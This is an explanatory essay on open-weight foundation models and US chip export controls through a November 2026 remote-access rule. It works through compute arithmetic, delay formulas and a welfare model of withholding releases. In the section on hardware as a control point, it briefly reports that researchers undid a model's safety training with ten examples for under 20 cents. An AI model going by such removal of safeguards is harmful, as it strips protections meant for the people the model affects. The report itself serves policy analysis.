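# Open-source and foundation models as drivers of AI progress, and what they mean for chip export controls

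## Foundation models, open weights and chip controls

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, to mark a change in how engineers built AI systems. Some years earlier, a team building a translator and a team building a spam filter would each have trained a separate model from scratch. By 2021, both could adapt the same general model. The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself but serves as the base for other systems, and it warned that the model's faults carry over to those systems. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, as are those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

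Developers train and run foundation models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China. Over the same period several developers, many of them Chinese, have published their models for anyone to download. Policymakers and researchers disagree about whether this openness defeats the export restrictions or makes them more important.

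### Why a model needs chips at every stage

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Compute is the processing work that chips do, counted in operations (single multiplications or additions). Training a model takes compute, as does training it further or using it.

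In training, the developer starts from random weights and feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, a program measures the error, and every weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. As a rule of thumb this takes six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a convenient example because OpenAI published its size, which leading developers now seldom do. It had 175 billion weights and saw about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

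6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

An H100, a widely used chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, performs at best about 990 trillion operations a second on numbers of the usual precision. At that rate, one H100 would take ten years to train GPT-3. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips. The chips must keep their copies of the weights in sync, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

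Further training starts from existing weights and produces a derivative model. A company might train a general model on thousands of examples of good legal drafting, or have it attempt programming problems and reinforce the successful attempts. The compute required varies enormously. One person with one chip can adapt a small model in an afternoon, while a leading laboratory may spend a large share of its compute on teaching a model to reason. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost.

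Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed. The chip does about two operations per weight for each token of the answer. For GPT-3, a thousand-word answer (some 1,300 tokens) takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, which an H100 running at peak speed would finish in half a second. Real inference is slower because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly, and memory speed is often the limit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the H100 and the newer H200 contain the same processor die. The H200 is better at inference because it has more and faster high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

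Generating one answer takes very little compute, but generating many can take as much as training. On these figures, training GPT-3 took as many operations as generating 700 million thousand-word answers, so a service that gave 30 million of them a day would match the training run in a little over three weeks. A company that downloads someone else's weights avoids the training compute but still needs inference compute for its users.

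### Open weights and open source

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse a customer or switch the model off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes how users can run such a model on their own computers, study it and modify it. No one can recall the weights once copies have spread.

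In January 2025, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems in written steps. The company published the weights and a paper about its methods, but not the training data or training code. Outsiders can therefore use and alter R1 but cannot repeat its training.

An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for others to rebuild it. OLMo, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle first released in 2024, meets that standard. The institute published the model's weights, its training code and its training text of about three trillion tokens. News reports and company announcements often also use "open source" for open-weight models that don't meet this standard.

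Open weights give recipients a finished model, so they don't need the compute that was used to train it. Open data and code show them how to train a similar model, which helps only those with enough chips to try. Most of the models in the dispute over chip exports are open-weight models, usually released with a technical paper that describes part of the training method.

### The two claims

The first claim, that open general-purpose models drive progress in AI, combines two separate ideas. One is that general-purpose models drive progress. Few people now dispute this, and closed models are as much evidence for it as open ones. The other is that openness itself speeds up progress, because thousands of teams can start from a published model, improve it and publish the result.

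Stanford HAI's account of Chinese AI gives the second idea some support. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and on its design. A little over two years later, DeepSeek released R1, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history. This sequence fits the idea but doesn't prove it. According to the same account, the best Chinese models soon stopped depending on American ones, and the brief also credits government support and developers who prioritized computational efficiency. Llama may have saved those laboratories a few months or a few years, but the order of events doesn't show which.

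The second claim is that this openness changes the case for restricting chip exports. People argue it in opposite directions:

- If a Chinese company can download a strong model for nothing and adapt it with a handful of chips, the restrictions withhold the tools while the product circulates freely, and they are pointless.
- If weights and methods are available to everyone, the chips needed to train the next model and to run the present one for millions of users are the last thing a government can still withhold, and the restrictions matter more than before.

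Both arguments start from the same fact but differ on how much compute a country still needs once the weights are free to download. Much therefore depends on the lag, meaning how many months after a comparable closed model the best open-weight model is released. If the lag is short, the best open-weight model is nearly as good as the best closed one.

### The chip controls from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls, which require sellers to get a licence before providing advanced AI chips, or access to them, to China and certain other countries. BIS announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, and under "case-by-case review" it may approve them. Many of the rules refer to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under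 a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau falls under the same rules.

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, according to its follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and the machines used to make the chips. A chip needed a licence if it combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips and legally sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

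The October 2023 rule closed that gap by dropping the test for link speed. Processing power alone could now trigger the licence requirement, and a second measure, processing power relative to the chip's area, caught smaller chips that a buyer might combine. BIS also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, to its Entity List of named parties that need special permission, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A provision that drew less notice at the time required a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country. In response to the new limits, Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker Hopper chip, to fall just below them.

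In December 2024 BIS put export controls on high-bandwidth memory, one of the parts China might use to build its own chips (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), the aim was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

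A week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to American chips, and it covered certain closed model weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months, during which the administration's policy on chip sales to China moved back and forth.

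In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of the H20 to China, and about three months later it said it would approve licences for them, as Built In recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Institute for Progress estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

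BIS put the H200 decision into force on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved license applications for the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided they meet certain conditions. For each chip, a seller may export to China and Macau at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and the exports may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, exceed the rule's performance limit and remain under the presumption of denial.

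The cap is generous. *New AI Chip Export Policy*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites analysts who put Nvidia's American sales at around two million H200s. The cap would then allow about one million to go to China, enough for the largest AI data centre in the world. But on 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told a congressional committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

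After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies disagreed about whether a Chinese firm's subsidiary outside China, such as one in Singapore, still needed a licence. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying Blackwell chips at scale through such subsidiaries (Reuters, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*). On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied to these subsidiaries all along, wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

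### Renting chips abroad: the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could apparently rent time on one in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in The National Law Review, links their rise to data centres that sold computing power to Chinese customers. The law seemed to permit these sales. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

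BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it. The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide when the supplier knows that the centre gives companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP".

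TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure of chip power in the US rules. Its formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length).

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-accumulate step, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula multiplies by bit length to put the two on a common scale. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

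The H100 version that large data centres use performs about 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulate steps a second, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it performs twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so the result is practically the same. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists the same TPP for the H200, which has the same processor die.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer set out in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). So the threshold in H100s is

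12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6.

A data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold, a number that press reports round to 750. For the B200, a Blackwell chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, the limit is 333.

At peak speed, 758 H100s perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is enough to repeat the GPT-3 training run in under five days, or in ten days to two weeks at the efficiency of real runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began, would take them more than four years. A Chinese customer below the threshold can therefore rent enough chips to adapt an existing open-weight model and serve it to many users, but not to train a leading model from scratch in a useful time. TPP also does not measure memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it can serve more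 users.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large order among sites that work as one, because the rule adds up the chips across "linked data centres", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data. The rule also applies after delivery. An operator that bought its chips lawfully for local customers needs a licence if it later rents more than the threshold to Chinese ones, even though the chips have not moved. The requirement extends to intermediaries, such as a firm in a third country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. A supplier must find out who owns the data centre's customers, and if the operator will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt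 if the operator files a report. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sees one important gap in the text, which does not settle whether an operator must add together the chips it rents to separate Chinese customers.

Data centres that were already selling significant compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. The rule does not define how much compute is significant for this purpose. Its obligations already apply, although BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027. The National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

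Existing operators may find their past conduct a harder problem than future compliance. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026), BIS maintains in the preamble that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it advises firms that read the words more narrowly to report themselves. This position is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on computing services and with its support for a bill in Congress that would give it authority over remote access.

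A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, though the 12-million limit still applies to what it rents to Chinese customers there. Holland & Knight add that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, unless all the parties involved are pre-approved.

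The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removes the country tiers and the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the provision that gives it authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without it, the controls would miss most of Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan. The classification for weights never covered models that anyone can download, so its repeal does not affect open-weight models.

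## Arguments and formal models of how openness bears on chip controls

How much compute a country still needs once it has the weights depends largely on how fast AI gets cheaper.

### Cheaper training and the leader's advantage

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They trace such falls to two sources: a dollar buys more operations as hardware improves, and a given number of operations yields a better model as algorithms improve. In their notation, an investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), and that budget yields a performance p = f_a(b). Together,

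p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).

Both functions rise over time, so f_c, called compute efficiency, rises too. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error in predicting text.

A rise in f_c lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a given investment can achieve, so the developers who were already ahead get better models too (the performance effect).

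Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency triples every year and that a capability requires 243 units of compute at year-0 efficiency. A large laboratory has 100 units, a medium-sized company has 10 and an individual has 1. The laboratory reaches the capability in year 1, when its compute is equivalent to 300 year-0 units. The company reaches it in year 3 and the individual in year 5, by which time the laboratory's compute is equivalent to 24,300 year-0 units. All three eventually reach the capability, but the laboratory stays about four years ahead of the individual throughout.

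The example assumes the simplest version of the model, in which spending stays constant, all developers benefit equally from new methods, and each can use only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues relax all of these assumptions. The largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others and have become reluctant to publish their algorithms, so their lead tends to widen. But if a leader publishes its weights, others can use the model without making that investment.

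Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing. But in direct contests, such as automated trading, even a slight lead can be worth a great deal.

The model by Pilz and colleagues applies easily to export controls, though they were not writing about them. Chip controls shrink the compute budgets of certain countries, but the access effect continues, so a restricted country still eventually reaches any given capability, only later. If a task has a performance ceiling, the delay stops mattering once the country reaches it. In a contest between models, such as a race to find a software flaw before the other side patches it, the delay matters for as long as it lasts.

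### How long a shortage of chips delays a country

A short calculation can roughly estimate the delay. Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which is raw training compute multiplied by the gain from better software. If new software halves the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

Suppose the leading developers' effective compute grows g-fold a year. A restricted developer has r times less, grows at the same rate and uses equally good software. It reaches the leaders' present level after t years, where

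g^t = r, so t = log r / log g.

For r = 10 and g = 12, the delay is 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

A g of 12 combines fourfold growth in raw compute with threefold growth in software efficiency. The latest figure for raw compute is somewhat higher. In November 2026, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, put growth in training compute for leading language models at 5× a year.

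Estimates of software progress vary far more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, or nearly 3× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay that also counts the later stages of training, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60× by looking only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. That catch-up rate is arguably the relevant one for a restricted country.

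*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China has 5% of US compute and is two years behind as a result. His estimate implies r = 20. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

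| Raw compute, growth per year | Software efficiency, growth per year | g | Delay if r = 10 | Delay if r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 11 months | 14 months |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 10 months | 13 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 5× | 60× | 300 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 14 months | 18 months |
| 5× | none | 5 | 17 months | 22 months |

Liang's two years is close to the 22 months in the last row, which does not account for software. Observed gaps are shorter. TIME reports that Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. At g = 15, a seven-month delay corresponds to r of about 5. One likely reason the observed gap is shorter is that a country's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how many chips one laboratory uses in its largest training run. Another is distillation, which Anthropic, the American developer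 of Claude, says can bring China's best models within a few months of America's.

The assumption of equal software is also doubtful. In an experiment described in the Epoch essay, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If most software progress works like this, a developer with few chips gets only part of the benefit from copying a method. It has to wait for its own compute to grow to get the rest, which moves the delay towards the last row of the table.

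Growth in training compute may slow as well. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, which it expects to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If the leading laboratories come to absorb most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as supply, and sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5× a year. The fifth row shows that slower growth would lengthen the delay, because the restricted developer's compute would also grow more slowly.

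Finally, r changes over time. Epoch AI found that the Chinese share of compute had been falling. If American compute grew 5× a year and Chinese compute 2.5×, r would double annually, and at g = 15 China would fall another three months behind each year.

### Downloading a model instead of training one

The simplest argument against chip controls is that training needs the most chips in one place, and a restricted country can skip training by downloading an open model.

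The delay formula makes this precise. If someone outside the controls publishes weights L months behind the frontier, the restricted country's delay falls to

min(L, 12 × log r / log g) months.

With r = 20 and g = 15, a country on its own is 13 months behind. If an American company regularly publishes models that are four months behind the frontier, the country is four months behind. Tightening the controls does not widen that gap as long as the company keeps publishing.

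The recipient can match the publisher but can't easily surpass it. In this example, the downloaded model represents about 41% of the leaders' effective compute, because 15^(−4/12) ≈ 0.41, and the recipient's own training budget is 5%. Even if the recipient could add its whole budget to the downloaded model without waste, it would reach 46% and be three and a half months behind instead of four, a gain of two weeks. Published weights therefore help a country that wants to use good models much more than one that wants to build the best model.

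Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a similar distinction for poorer countries, most of which have no chips suitable for advanced training. They can download smaller models, run them on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs. But Gomes notes that prices have fallen steeply for running models, while training capacity remains concentrated. A government that relies on weights from other developers also depends on those developers continuing to publish new ones.

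Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes much further and argues that scale in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, no longer protects anyone's lead. Grogan cites DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The argument has some support, since the Epoch essay also observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably thanks to better data.

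But Grogan's own account of where progress now comes from includes later training and "test-time compute" (letting a model reason at length before it answers), both of which need chips. Grogan expects inference to become the main continuing cost of AI and a new area of strategic competition. If so, a country short of chips has the same problem at a later stage. A more cautious version of the argument, in the online journal Just Security, is that controls can still gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world.

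### Efficient models and the demand for chips

Several of the best-known open-weight models also need unusually little computing power to run, which suggests a second argument against the controls. If a model needs fewer chips per answer, a small stock of chips can serve more people, so restricting the stock has less effect.

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, with a routing step selecting the relevant parts. At two operations per weight, that is 74 billion operations per token instead of 1.34 trillion. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms across the industry cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year, after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition.

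Prices can differ by much more than that. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated the cost of running several models through a long simulated cyberattack. The figures were roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026). These estimates use advertised prices, which may be well above or below what the computing costs the company.

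Reducing the number of operations a model needs doesn't reduce its need for memory to the same degree. The chips have to hold all of DeepSeek-V3's weights, and at one byte per weight it would take nine H100s to hold them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. If those were H100s, the 757 that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence would be enough for eleven copies.

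The larger weakness of the argument is that people tend to want more answers when answers get cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that demand for compute did not fall after R1, and that people used both open and closed models more. It also found that Kimi K3 offered no clear economic advantage over rival frontier models after accounting for its token use and speed.

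More efficient inference also helps both sides. If a new method available to both cuts the compute needed for inference to a third, a country with a twentieth of its rival's chips can serve three times as many users as before, and so can its rival. This is the performance effect applied to running models instead of training them. Efficiency gains weaken the controls only where a fixed amount of AI is enough, for instance when an agency needs to translate a certain number of documents a day.

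### Scarcity as a spur

Some critics argue that the controls will eventually become useless because of the efficiency and the Chinese chip industry they produce. The controls give laboratories a strong reason to use fewer chips, and Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers instead of Nvidia.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, and argued that Tencent could power it with H20s by using software that got the most out of the weaker chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also describes Chinese laboratories as working around their hardware limits, though it acknowledges that the controls limit their compute. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, linked the laboratories' focus on efficiency to their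 limited access to compute and capital.

For innovation driven by scarcity to make up for the shortage of chips, Chinese software would have to improve faster than American software for several years. If its efficiency doubled relative to American software each year, it would take a little over four years to offset a twentyfold shortage. Openness makes that harder, because a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights and methods shares its efficiency gains with American competitors, who can apply them to far more chips. Chinese laboratories get little in return, since the leading American developers publish less than they used to. Scarcity may well have made Chinese laboratories inventive, but their inventions don't give them a lasting advantage as long as they publish them.

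The second half of the argument is that openness does help China with chips. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware directly to a model whose weights are public. This reduces the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which has long kept developers from switching to other suppliers. Liang says Chinese products are rapidly eroding this advantage for Nvidia. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also cites earlier research suggesting that the restrictions spurred China to replace foreign technology.

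Huawei is constrained by how many chips it can make. Liang said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that there are not enough Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. Published weights make each Huawei chip more useful but don't help Huawei make more chips. The forecast could be too low if Chinese memory makers expand quickly, and the argument from scarcity would then look much stronger.

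### Hardware as the last control point

Supporters and critics of chip controls agree that nobody can recall published weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer monitor a downloaded copy for misuse, investigate abuse or update the safeguards. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make and ship, so supporters conclude that governments should control the hardware instead.

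Anthropic took a related position in a July 2026 statement, rejecting a ban on open-weight models and asking for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. It reasoned that models improve predictably with compute, so China, whose chip production is limited, can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because the closed models it sells compete with open ones.

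Anthropic's main worry, though, is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model, perhaps in secret, and give it only to its army and security services. That danger would be just as strong a reason for controls if nobody had ever published a model. The argument that openness strengthens the case for controls therefore has to rest on Anthropic's secondary worry, that criminals or terrorists will misuse public models.

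Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but they can't affect copies of models already in circulation, and many dangerous uses need too little hardware for any plausible export rule to prevent them. Commey notes that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, published in 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

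Controlling hardware is also harder than the argument implies. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent compute or combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule now covers renting, but it still relies on suppliers to identify their customers' customers. Faced with the same difficulty, Gomes instead proposes building mechanisms into chips to verify what they are running, so that weights could circulate widely under supervision. This would control hardware without banning exports, but it would take years to reach the chips already in use.

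### Chips for running models

A stronger argument for the controls is that a downloaded model still needs compute for inference. A country with good weights but few chips can demonstrate and study AI but can't use it throughout its economy. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* distinguishes between innovation, the development of new capabilities, and diffusion, their wide use. It argues that as reasoning models and AI agents need more inference, the United States should also aim its controls at China's inference capacity.

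Chinese companies have run short of computing power even when they had their own model weights. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, published its GLM 4.7 model and then had to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of the earlier daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also degrades regularly.

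How much a shortage of inference chips matters depends on what the United States wants to prevent. The shortage is a serious obstacle to Chinese companies trying to supply AI to the world. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* calls compute the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are close to parity. But the shortage does little to keep a capable model from an intelligence service, since a service that needs a few hundred copies will get chips ahead of any consumer app.

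The International Center for Law & Economics says the case for the controls also depends on a prediction that transformative AI will arrive within two or three years. If it does, a 13-month delay would cover much of the decisive period. If the period is ten years, China has time to build its own chip supply, and the main effect of the controls may have been to speed this up. The forecast for Huawei runs only to 2028, so it supports the case for controls over the shorter period but doesn't cover the longer one.

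### Controls at the source of open models

Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, which complicates the argument about skipping training. Kimi K3 topped a leaderboard for website coding in blind tests by developers, as Cheung and Wang report, and downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. If the publisher is itself under the controls, L is no longer independent of them. It becomes roughly

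L = 12 × log r / log g,

with r measured for the publisher.

In that case, publication doesn't shorten the lag for China as a whole, because the best Chinese laboratory can't download a better model than its own. It still shortens the lag a lot for everyone else. At g = 15, a firm with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would be about 31 months behind, but only 13 if it downloaded a model from a laboratory with a twentieth of their compute. Tighter controls would also delay all these users. If the controls raised the Chinese laboratory's r from 20 to 40, L would grow from 13 months to 16 for everyone using its models, including a hospital in Brazil and a ministry in Beijing.

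This is the most persuasive version of the claim that openness strengthens the case for the controls, because they slow the open frontier wherever people use it. It holds only if American and other unrestricted developers publish nothing better, since the smaller L sets the open frontier, and if Chinese laboratories get their capability mainly from chips. Distillation breaks the link between chips and capability, because a laboratory that learns from a hosted American model can keep L small even as its own r grows.

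The controls may also affect whether Chinese companies publish model weights at all. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* gives limited access to chips as one reason to release weights, because a laboratory that can't serve many users while training its next model can let others run its current one. Companies with more to lose from publishing are less open. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and that Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing its weights. Looser controls could therefore lead to better Chinese models but fewer open ones. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and Chinese companies also have other reasons to release weights, such as winning the trust of foreign customers who would not use a Chinese company's hosted service.

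### A welfare model of withholding a release

Whether a laboratory should publish a dangerous model depends partly on who could get an equivalent anyway. Commey (2026) models this as a problem of delay. A planner chooses among four policies for a model that already exists: controlled access through the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The potential users fall into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries can pursue substitutes if the laboratory withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers mostly depend on what is public. Defenders, such as software maintainers, are numerous and often poorly equipped.

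Under controlled access, adversaries obtain a substitute at a random time T_S and defenders at T_D. These times follow exponential distributions with rates λ_S and λ_D, so the chance of success per unit of time is constant and the average wait is 1/λ. In the baseline, λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70 per year, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

Harm at any moment rises with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and opportunistic misuse adds to it. Welfare under a policy is

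W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

Here b is the flow of benefits from access, H is the expected harm, ρ is the planner's discount rate, and I is a one-time, irreversible loss, such as the permanent circulation of the weights.

The central result is that withholding gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. In the baseline the difference is 0.18 years, or about two months. Publication adds an expected q × e^(−λt) to a group's capability at time t, where q is the model's usefulness to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute if the model had been withheld. In the baseline, this gain after one year is 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so publication helps defenders slightly more, even though the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries.

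That alone doesn't justify publication, since opportunistic attackers also gain and the release is irreversible. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that a faster adversary always strengthens the case for publication relative to controlled access. In some cases publication is better once the adversary's speed, λ_S, passes a threshold, and in others the same policy is better at every speed. Early access for defenders helps only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 per year and adversaries substitute at 4 per year, a one-year head start works 11% of the time.

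Commey also ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These are shares of the chosen scenarios, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the input ranges. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Commey invented the baseline values for illustration, so the model shows which quantities matter but can't be used to decide what a laboratory should do.

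Chip controls enter the model through λ_S, the sum of the rates of separate routes: independent development, theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and other countries' releases. The controls slow independent development. If that route contributes 0.25 of the adversaries' total rate of 0.95 and the controls halve it, the average wait rises from 12.6 months to 14.5. A slower adversary strengthens the case for withholding a model, so chip controls and closed models reinforce each other. An American laboratory that publishes a frontier model gives up part of what the controls gained.
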